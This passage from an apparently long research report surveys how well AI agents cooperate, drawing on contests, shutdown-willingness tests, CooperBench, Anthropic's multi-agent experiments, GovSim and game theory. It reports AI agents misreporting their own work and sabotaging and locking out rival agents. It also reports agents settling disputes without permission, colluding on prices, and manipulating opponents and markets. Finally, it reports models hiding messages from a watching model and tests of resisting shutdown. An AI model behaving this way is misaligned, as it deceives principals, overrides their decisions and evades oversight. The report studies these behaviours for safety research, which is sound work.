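| Haggling | Merchants agree on a sale | Each wants a better price |
| Labour action | Enough strikers win higher wages for all | Anyone who keeps working earns that day's wage |
| State formation | Two villages unite against raiders | Each elder must also satisfy their own villagers |
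| Reality show | Contestants cooperate in games such as the prisoner's dilemma | They can talk first, but may not keep their word |

Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, so that a richer team could not win by paying for a better one. Teams did not train the model, but wrote the code that controlled what it remembered, what it was asked and what it calculated. They could practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones with different settings, partners and numbers of players. A few included uncooperative partners to test whether agents could avoid being exploited.

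The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in each scenario. Results varied widely between scenarios, and in one the average approached 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in practice runs, which suggests they had fitted their designs to the public scenarios.

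Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they thought it required. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. These abilities seem to have generalised worst. But with eight labels spread over 14 scenarios, the effect of any one label is hard to isolate, and a scenario that calls for persuasion may be difficult for other reasons.

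The rankings were less stable than the averages. The organisers mainly used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a competitor gains points by beating others. The entry rated highest in the main test was rated lowest when the five finalists and the baseline played one another. The eventual winner had ranked fourth in the main test, and other reasonable ways of combining that test's results placed it anywhere from second to thirteenth. Its designer had tried to make it find common ground with other agents while still taking into account its own expected profit.

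Some teams tried other ways to score highly. One designed its agent to manipulate opponents by repeating their stated plans in altered form, and another designed its agent to detect copies of itself and cooperate with them. Copy detection might help an agent in resident mode without making it better at cooperating with strangers. The average of 0.426 is also for agents built around one small model from 2024, so it does not indicate how well newer models would do.

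### Inferring separate abilities

In the 2023 Melting Pot contest, the scenarios let agents do well without cooperating. Twenty-three teams reached the final test, which had 51 unfamiliar scenarios on four substrates. The winning team had written rules by hand for each substrate, including ways to tell its own agents from strangers. Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background players with low ones. In one recording, two focal agents killed the only stranger and then peacefully divided the territory.

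Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, tried to find out which abilities lay behind these results. They used labels that marked whether each scenario demanded reciprocity, forgiveness, following conventions and so on, and kept seven demands. For each entry they estimated seven abilities between 0 and 1, one for each demand, and an eighth number called the base chance, which applies when a demand is absent. The predicted score in a scenario is

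f₁ × f₂ × ... × f₇,

where each f is the matching ability if the scenario makes that demand, and the base chance if it does not. Because the numbers are multiplied, strength in one ability does not remove the penalty for weakness in another. A statistical procedure then finds the values that best fit the entry's actual scores, with a range of uncertainty for each.

One high-scoring entry had a base chance of 0.837, a reciprocity ability of 0.416 and a visitor ability of 0.974. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.837⁷, or about 0.29. If the scenario demands reciprocity, one factor of 0.837 becomes 0.416 and the prediction falls to 0.14. If the scenario instead makes the entry a visitor, the prediction rises to 0.33. A demand lowers the predicted score only if the matching ability is below the base chance, so the two have to be compared.

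Higher-scoring entries tended to have higher base chances, meaning they did better where the labelled demands were absent. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues suggest that leading teams may have concentrated on situations where cooperation brought little advantage, which is consistent with the winner's use of hand-written rules. But a high base chance could also reflect general competence, such as skill at navigating a map.

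The quality of the profiles depends on the labels given to the scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning applied to the same scenarios, so no analysis of the scores could separate them. Tešić and colleagues kept only the label "teaching". They also dropped demands that were associated with higher scores, since a demand should make a task harder. This simplifies the model but may discard real abilities. For most entries, the profiles predicted scores on test data better than the entry's average score did, though methods that do not estimate abilities were slightly more accurate. In the Concordia contest, the same technique identified persuasion as the main difference between the best agents and the baseline.

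### Telling concern from calculation

An ability profile shows where an agent cooperates but not why. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, by Andrew Perrault and Bryan Wilder, sets out experiments to distinguish whether an agent values another's success for its own sake or helps because it expects to benefit. If the rewards of an agent's copies came to conflict with its own, the agent should keep helping them if it cares about them, and stop if it helped only because they shared its goals.

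In a simplified version of their model, the value of an action to an agent is

its direct gain + what it expects to gain later by cooperating + w × the other's gain,

where w is how much it cares about the other. Suppose an agent gives up 10 credits so that its partner gets 20. It may expect at least 10 credits' worth of benefit later, or w may be at least 0.5, or some combination of the two may be enough. The choice alone cannot reveal which. An experimenter therefore has to change something that affects one explanation and not the other.

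| What the experimenter changes | Prediction if the agent calculates | Prediction if the agent cares | Informative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether future partners will see the choice | More generous when they will | No difference | A difference shows calculation |
| The gift, from credits to something with little later use | Little reason to give | Still gives | Giving suggests concern |
| The partner's description, without changing how useful the partner is | No difference | May differ | A difference shows concern |
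| The partner's description, in a way that does change its usefulness | Differs | May or may not differ | No difference counts against calculation |

For each of the last two tests, only one of the two possible results is informative. If an agent treats two equally useful partners alike, it may care about both equally or about neither. If it treats a more useful partner better, it may be doing so for its own benefit, or it may like that partner more. Each test also depends on the change affecting only what the experimenter intended, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several tests.

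These tests were applied in the simulation where GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 earned credits to keep running. Upkeep cost 10 credits a round, and an instance would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. Each model chose between two packages of work, which paid different amounts to itself and to another instance.

To measure how much a model valued another instance's credits, Perrault and Wilder had it choose between 40 credits for the other instance and 40β for itself, and adjusted β until it chose each option about half the time. A β of 1 means the model values the other instance's credits as much as its own. They also tested whether a model would accept its own shutdown. With a balance of 9, it could take 1 credit and survive, or take nothing, be shut down, and let the other instance earn 10,000. A third test reversed the roles, so the model could earn 100 credits by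 letting the other instance be shut down.

To create a gift with little later use, they relied on the models' preferences for certain kinds of work. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to choose labelling data over tutoring, even when this cost it some credits. A model could give up one or two of its preferred tasks so that the other instance would get two or four more of them. Claude seemed to prefer variety to any single kind of task, so its menu offered a more varied set of tasks.

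### What the tests found

GPT-5.6 Sol valued a partner's credits as much as its own when the partner was described as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals, and valued other partners' credits less. It was more generous when its choices were public, with preferred tasks as well as credits, which suggests calculation. But it was far more willing to be shut down for the continuation than for the fork, although the two are equally useful partners. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that it is concerned for partners that seem close to it and calculating towards the rest. GLM 5.3 behaved in a broadly similar way.

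This interpretation depends on what an agent counts as itself. A model that regards a continuation as its own future might accept shutdown out of self-interest, much as people save for retirement. GPT-5.6 Sol was also quite willing to let its continuation be shut down when that earned it 100 credits. It behaved as if only the pair's total mattered, which fits treating the credits as shared at least as well as it fits caring about the other instance.

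Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own and usually gave up its preferred mix of tasks to improve its partner's. It chose much the same way whether or not its choices were public, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its generosity to concern for its partners. The main exception was a partner that had spent most of its spare resources on video games, which Claude was more willing to let shut down. One estimate for Claude is weak because, when choices were public, it refused to answer 43 of the 48 requests about accepting shutdown for its continuation.

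The models' stated reasons were incomplete, so simply asking for them would not be enough. Perrault and Wilder used a language model to check whether the reasoning behind each choice mentioned the motive under study. When choices became public, most of GLM 5.3's change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned reputation or reciprocity. GLM 5.3 also treated the partner that played video games differently when assigning tasks, but did not clearly give the video games as the reason. Several of GPT-5.6 Sol's changes in behaviour hardly appeared in its reasoning summaries, though its full reasoning was not available.

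The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected they were being tested. GLM 5.3 mentioned that the situation might be artificial in 19% of ordinary responses, Claude in 4% and GPT-5.6 Sol almost never. Even when told outright in the instructions that this was an evaluation, GLM mentioned it in only 46% of responses and Claude in 29%. A model can therefore have this information without mentioning it, so these rates are minimum estimates of how often models recognise a test.

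### How much depends on the wording

Perrault and Wilder warn that current models do not have very stable dispositions in this area. Changing a task's framing, or the role suggested in the instructions, can dramatically change what a model does. They therefore expect their results to generalise poorly to other settings, and present the methods as preparation for future models with more settled preferences.

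Simpler games show the same sensitivity. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the game at the well. In one version the choices are "Cooperate" and "Defect", and in the other they are to cooperate fairly with the other person or to exploit them for personal gain. Both tell the model to maximise its points. Although the payoffs are the same, a model trained on human writing might well respond differently to the two wordings. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) compares these wordings with a third about risk, and varies how earlier rounds are presented to the model.

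The way a game is described can have a large effect on how much models cooperate. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends instead of as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The estimate covers three models and four games, but it relies on rates reconstructed from published results, so it is weaker evidence than a new experiment would be. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested two social dilemmas in which a default choice was already filled in for the model. The default had less influence when the wording gave permission to change it and more when the wording sounded like an instruction. The wording had a larger effect than which model was tested.

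Multiplying every payoff by the same number can change how much a model cooperates, even though it doesn't change which choice is better. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000 and found that the effect on cooperation varied with the language of the prompt. Language may not fully explain this variation, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the objective differently.

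Testers could treat wording like partners, by writing each scenario in several equivalent versions and including them all in the average. They would also need to report how much the scores vary. If rephrasing a scenario changes one model's score by more than the gap between two models, the test cannot show which one cooperates better.

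## How well do current AI systems cooperate?

Programming offers a test of cooperation that depends less on wording, because the finished code either passes or fails its tests. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two AI agents make different additions to the same program. For example, one agent might change how a program saves images while the other adds backups to the same process. The researchers checked that the additions were compatible by writing code that contained all of them. But the additions tend to involve the same parts of the program, and in 77% of tasks even the researchers' own separate solutions clashed.

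Each agent works on its own copy of the program, sees only its own assignment, and can message its partner at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both additions. The pair succeeds only if every test passes, so the agents have a common interest, and any failure to fit their work together is miscoordination.

In the original experiments, published in January 2026, pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks. A single agent that received both assignments succeeded about twice as often. On a sample of 46 tasks where pairs did unusually well, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent brought another addition that had to pass. But success fell more than it would have if the additions had succeeded or failed independently,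 in which case the result for pairs would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four.

Dividing the work does not have to cause so many failures. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three in ten. Weak programming does not explain the gap, because the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could do its own part alone.

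### Why pairs of coding agents failed

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashes between their edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. When the first message contained a plan, 29.4% of pairs produced clashing edits, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines but worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values their code would use, and the combined program failed.

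Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist. In another 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. For instance, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged program. In the remaining 26%, the agents failed to communicate, such as when one did not answer a direct question. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a clash, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section.

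Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, though they did not test this. Developers teach models to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent cannot check what its partner has done in a separate copy of the program, so it has to trust what its partner says. Their suggested remedies, such as pasting the exact code that the other agent will rely on, would give that agent evidence instead.

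Newer models can adapt to a partner's work when they are given the relevant facts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to adjust to a change made elsewhere in a shared project. Every model failed every time when it wasn't told about the change. When they were told, the frontier models always adapted, and a small model did so 60% of the time. In CooperBench, the agents had to tell each other about such changes, and they often did so badly or ignored what they were told.

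### Later scores on shared programming

In May 2026 the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), published results comparing GPT-5.5 as a single agent, as two equal partners, and as a team of two in which one agent led. The team shared a task list and a scratchpad, and the leader combined both agents' work before submitting it.

Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the 652 tasks and excluded 183, mostly because the tests required something that the instructions left out, left unclear or contradicted. In one task, the instructions called an option "compress" but the tests called it "compression". The table shows GPT-5.5's success rates before and after they removed these tasks.

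| Arrangement | All 652 tasks | Remaining 469 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal partners | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Leader and member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two equal partners still did worse than one agent, but only by 5 to 7 percentage points. GPT-5 pairs had succeeded only about half as often as one agent. Some of the improvement may come from the software that runs the agents, which had also changed. On a sample of about 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 pairs succeeded 50% of the time with one such program and 42% with another. The gap was still large for another strong model, Claude Opus 4.6. Out of 47 tasks, one agent solved 26, while two equal partners solved only 13.

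The organisation of the team mattered a great deal. In another sample, the team succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks with all its tools, 20 of 48 without the task list, and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Having a leader also prevented a failure seen among equal partners, who in 32% of cases copied from each other until both submitted identical code with only one of the two additions. But the leader typically worked for another two minutes after the other agent had finished, which made the team slower than a single agent. Most of the remaining failures, with or without a leader, came from merged code that would not run.

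Du and colleagues kept the two partners equal and gave them a system for making their own rules. After repeated problems, the agents propose rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code, and software enforces the ones they adopt. With this system, two Claude Opus 4.6 agents solved 28 of the 47 tasks, more than double the 13 that the same model solved as ordinary partners. The single agent solved 26, so the difference is too small to count as an advantage over working alone.

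Stronger models may also lose less performance as teams grow. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well agents plan physical tasks together. The average success rate across all models fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, but the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable.

### Searching and building in large groups

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported experiments with much larger groups of Claude models. In one, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They had the same instructions, their own virtual computers, and access to a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new.

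The group of Claude Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3.2 per million. However, about half of the group's flaws were outside the core code where the independent agents had to look. Within the core code, the group and the independent agents found roughly the same number of flaws per token.

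Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easiest to find, which the independent agents did not have. The group's agents still used this freedom well, building their own tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so using both methods would make sense. The task was also forgiving, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil the others' work.

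A second experiment required agents to depend on one another. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some groups were told only to form teams and work together, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive who assigned the work. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. They had baffling interfaces and ran at speeds that didn't suit people.

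The models nevertheless worked together in very different ways. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes respectively, but few were accepted into the shared program. The agents abandoned many of them after they conflicted with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself, so the number of accepted changes alone is not a good measure of teamwork. Only Sonnet 5 agents often edited the same files as others and still got most of their changes accepted.

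### Sharing what each agent knows

Anthropic also tested whether groups could combine facts when no single member knew them all. Suppose four agents must choose between two flats. They all know the same two good points about flat A. Flat B has four good points, but each agent knows only a different one of them. Each agent therefore starts with more reasons to choose A, even though B has more good points overall. The agents will choose correctly only if they share the facts that they alone know and take the others' facts seriously.

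Groups of four Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 such cases. Groups of other Claude models did so in only 17% to 36%, though a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The agents could evaluate the evidence when they had it, so most of the groups' errors came from the discussion. Human groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows.

In a related test, one agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so it could discover the liar by comparing them. Newer models generally did better. As the source lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Simply making a model more trusting or more suspicious would improve one of these results at the expense of the other. Mythos 5 did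 well on both, so it must have trusted more selectively.

Models also differ in whether they share information without being asked. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) gave agents a shared memory where they could leave information for one another. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 valid trials, Claude Sonnet 5 agents in 2 of 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none of 50. General ability does not explain the differences, since the much weaker GPT-5 Nano coordinated in 45 of 49. In the study's main experiment, most of the variation came from whether agents wrote anything to the shared memory. Sonnet 5 shared work better than any other model in Anthropic's game-building test, but agents in that test were told to work together.

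### Agents with incompatible orders

In Anthropic's harshest test, three copies of a model had conflicting instructions to convert the same program into different programming languages. The copies started with no information about one another. Each run had a four-hour limit, and Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own, and in many runs one agent locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce in which all three agents agreed to stop or to settle the matter some other way. In some of these runs, one agent first locked the others out and later restored their access. In many of the successful runs across the models, agents apologised, removed their harmful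 code and asked for a human to decide.

The 98% therefore measures how the conflicts ended, not how the agents behaved during them. More capable models could also take forceful action faster. An agent that blocks a colleague's work for an hour may do lasting damage even if it apologises afterwards.

Agents can stop fighting each other and still neglect their principals' interests. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best, and the losers gave up their assignments. The agent working in the programming language Rust had looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own version. The contest ended the fighting, but nobody had given the agents permission to settle the question. Asking the people who had issued the contradictory orders would have been slower but more faithful to them.

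### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often act alike even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of the project the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to one another first. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. They also colluded in a pricing game.

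Similar choices are especially harmful when agents need the same limited resource, because a mistake that would be harmless in one agent can overwhelm a system when every agent makes it. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system that could handle only a few at a time. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

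Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, explain why copies find it hard to divide work without talking. Suppose two copies each choose one of K balls, and each picks ball k with probability pₖ. Neither sees the other's choice in time, so the chance that they pick the same ball is

p₁² + p₂² + ... + p_K²,

and the chance that they pick different balls is 1 minus this sum. If both always choose the same favourite, they match every time and never divide the work. If they choose among eight balls at random, they pick different balls seven times in eight but match only one time in eight. Randomness therefore helps with tasks that the agents should divide and hurts with tasks that they must do together.

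Yuan and colleagues tested copies of an AI system in games with two kinds of ball. An agent could collect one kind only if its partner chose something else, and the other kind only if both agents chose it at once. With randomness switched off, the copies never finished a game that required them to split up, even when one was labelled "leader" and the other "follower". Predicting the partner's choice had limited benefit. The predictions were over 90% accurate when the agents had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones. A copy that predicts its partner's choice and avoids it doesn't account for its partner doing the same.

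The remedy was for each agent to work out a division of labour from the situation and the agents' known roles, and then do its own part. For example, the leader might take the balls on the left and the follower those on the right. Agents that did this succeeded 99.6% of the time, compared with 71.1% for agents that predicted their partners. The agents' similarity then became useful, because they tended to work out the same division.

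Some current models can also prepare for partners they have never met. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that would cooperate with unknown partners in a newer version of Overcooked, the kitchen game. The agents could test their programs only with copies of themselves, and the researchers then paired programs from separate attempts. In one kitchen, agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored 172 with their training partners but only 36 with partners from separate training. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with copies of themselves and 196 with programs from separate attempts.

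Coding agents achieved the best scores with independently made partners in all six kitchens, and their programs also worked with those written by other companies' models. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these scores, because GPT-6 Astra could not correctly name any of the kitchens but still outperformed every older method. In one version of the cooperative card game Yokai, programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.5 and 6.9 with independent partners, while a small sample of human pairs averaged 5.7. An earlier study with models such as GPT-5.2 found poor coordination even in simple tasks, but those models had to write their programs in one attempt, without testing them. In all these games, both players want the same result.

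### Restraint at a shared lake

GovSim, the 2024 simulation described in *Cooperate or Collapse*, adds a conflict of interest. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately and then discuss the results. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the limit. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the agents can empty the lake in the third.

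Most of the 15 models tested emptied the resource quickly. The researchers also used two other settings with the same arithmetic, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Across all three settings, GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for a full year in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus managed 46.7%, and most models never lasted the year. Letting the models talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%. When the researchers added a newcomer that pursued only its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

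Later versions of the experiment give higher scores, but they also changed the rules. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a pool worth $120 that regrows in the same way. An agent's payoff each round is a third of the amount it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking another $3 therefore raises an agent's own payoff by 0.25 (1 from taking more, minus 0.75 from leaving less) and lowers each of the other three agents' payoffs by 0.75. Borah also tested versions in which one agent chooses last, after seeing what the others took. This agent is either a "boss", which has the same limit as everyone else, or a "king", which can take everything that remains. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds, in five runs per model and condition.

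| Model | Equal power | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |

GPT-4o scored 53.3% in GovSim and 100% here, so a newer model can't explain the improvement. The new game is probably easier, because agents with equal power can each take at most $30 and everyone earns something from what they leave. High scores among equals are also weak evidence of how a model will behave with power over others. For example, GPT-5 was perfectly restrained as a citizen or a boss, but its groups never lasted with a king.

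Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used the lake scenario again with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each agent had to catch seven tons a round or live off its savings. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving. That share rose to 75.0% when agents could also write rules as computer code and vote on them. The difference could be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In both conditions, many groups of fairly recent models still mismanaged a lake with enough fish for everyone.

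When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, almost no group avoided starvation, with or without rules. Agents often proposed expelling a member, but voted down nearly every proposal that named one. In a separate test of one expulsion law, approval was 8% when voters could see who would be removed, and 55% when the removal was postponed and the ballot named nobody. These refusals are arguably not a failure to cooperate, since expulsion helps the remaining agents at one member's expense. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised the survival rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and nearly all the groups that survived did so by sharing the reserve and keeping all five members.

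### Willingness varies between companies and versions

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games. Some matches paired models from different companies, and others used fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The models coordinated about equally well when their interests agreed, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85. But in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the game at the well, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

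Newer models did not consistently cooperate more than older ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. A company that replaces its agent's model with a newer one could therefore get an agent that is much more or less cooperative in negotiations, without noticing any change in its ability.

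Models that otherwise behaved similarly differed in the last of the ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round, compared with 10% to 20% typically for people. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but it may also not have reasoned backwards from the end. A model that keeps cooperating to the end benefits its principal by being a reliable partner to others, but it also makes the principal easier to exploit.

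A high average is more useful if the model cooperates mainly with partners who cooperate in return. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 did this in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026). Their cooperation averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. It was also higher with partners who had a good reputation (61.9) than with those who had a bad one (41.5). This is more encouraging than the result from CoopEval, where models made poor use of reputation.

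### What copies of one model cannot reveal

Most of these experiments tested a model alongside copies of itself. Anthropic used only Claude models, and all the agents in each of Borah's groups ran on the same model. Agents that meet in a real market will often come from different companies and have different instructions and memories. Anthropic expects them to behave less uniformly than its own agents did, which should reduce the risk of them all making the same mistake at once.

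Copies of one model may cooperate worse or better than different models would. Copies collide when they have to divide work, but they may find it easier to guess each other's conventions and accept each other's proposals. Three Mythos 5 agents that reason alike may all see the appeal of a truce, while a Mythos 5 agent facing two Opus 4.6 agents might offer one and be locked out. Anthropic's test doesn't show whether that would happen, because every run used three copies of the same model.

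The few experiments with mixed groups are inconclusive. Curvo and Dragomir (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, found that stronger models could lead weaker ones to adopt similar behaviour at the lake. But the greedy newcomer in the original GovSim study often led its group away from cooperation. CooperBench could test mixed pairs on its existing tasks. Six additions to one program form 15 pairs, which gives 15 tests for two copies of the same model. Two different models could do each pair twice, swapping parts, which gives 30.

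Experiments that mixed models would still leave out conflict between principals. The coding agents in CooperBench shared the goal of making the same program work, and the agents searching for flaws had the same instructions. The fishing agents had competing interests, but no owner who would lose money if they caught too little. Anthropic's experiment with a conflict over programming languages came closest to having agents serve different people, and the agents behaved worst in it.

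## Can the same abilities do harm?

Most cooperative capabilities are dual-use to some degree, meaning they are useful for harm as well as for good. The Claude agents that fought over a programming language needed to understand one another both to fight and to make peace. An agent that disguised its program as a rival's had to work out beforehand what the rival would look for.

### Three ways for groups of agents to fail

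Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents want and by whether anybody wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one of their experiments, two models controlled cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. When one model was trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

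Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any result in a mixed-motive situation that leaves a joint gain unused, so it covers the two pump agents as well as wars and lawsuits. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing shops fix their prices.

Better cooperative abilities should reduce miscoordination, because the agents already share a goal. Hammond and colleagues warn that the same abilities may worsen conflict and collusion, since in those cases the agents' goals are opposed to the result people want.

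### Deception and hidden messages

An agent that can work out what others believe can also work out which lies they would accept. The scheduling assistant described earlier kept track of who knew what, so it could see which message B and C each needed. If its principal wanted to avoid the meeting, the assistant could falsely tell B that C was busy all afternoon, knowing that B had no information to contradict this.

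Understanding can also help an agent take advantage of others without lying. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 20 for something that costs the seller 10. If the seller's agent knows this limit, it can ask for 19 and refuse to go lower. Both sides still gain, but the seller gets 9 of the 10 available. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the harmful behaviours studied in its simulations, along with agents misreporting private information to their partners in a joint task. Buyers who expect sellers to exploit their limits have a reason to hide them, and hidden limits are a standard cause of failed negotiations.

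Some agents learn to deceive because it helps them meet their training goal. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent that was trained only to make a profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders. They also report that spoofing, a trick that gives a false impression of supply or demand, can be adapted to evade better detectors but becomes less effective as a result. A detector can therefore reduce the harm even if it doesn't catch every case.

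Communication can also be used secretly. In steganography, the sender hides a message inside innocent-looking text. Hammond and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment in which one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT-3.5 18% and GPT-2 never. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the watcher lacked, so the common ground that makes honest messages easier to convey also makes secret ones harder to spot.

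### Threats

Commitment devices can make both promises and threats credible. Suppose the two farms have signed a contract to hold back, so that each earns 3. Farm A's agent now demands 5 of their combined 6 and threatens to ruin the well if farm B refuses, which would leave both farms with nothing. B's agent can reason that, after a refusal, farm A would lose 3 and gain nothing by ruining the well. It therefore refuses, so A's agent has no reason to make the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, explains that one-off threats between rational agents fail for this reason. People are less predictable, and in experiments they often reject an unfair share of money even though both sides then get nothing.

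If A's agent can bind itself to carry out the threat, B's agent must choose between keeping 1 and getting 0, so it gives in. But B's agent may also be able to bind itself. The table shows what the farms earn, with farm A's earnings first, if each agent decides whether to bind itself before seeing what the other has done.

| | B's agent makes no threat | B's agent binds itself to a threat |
|---|---|---|
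| A's agent makes no threat | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A's agent binds itself to a threat | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken. If the other agent makes a binding threat with probability q, an agent earns 5(1 − q) on average by making one too, and 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, by making none. These are equal when q is 2/3, so in the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each makes the threat with probability 2/3. Both make it, and ruin the well, in 4/9 of cases. Each farm earns about 1.67 on average, instead of the 3 it would earn if neither agent made the threat.

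An agent can do better by committing first, as long as the other agent sees the commitment in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls the resulting rush to commit a commitment race and compares it to a game of chicken in which both drivers throw their steering wheels out of the window.

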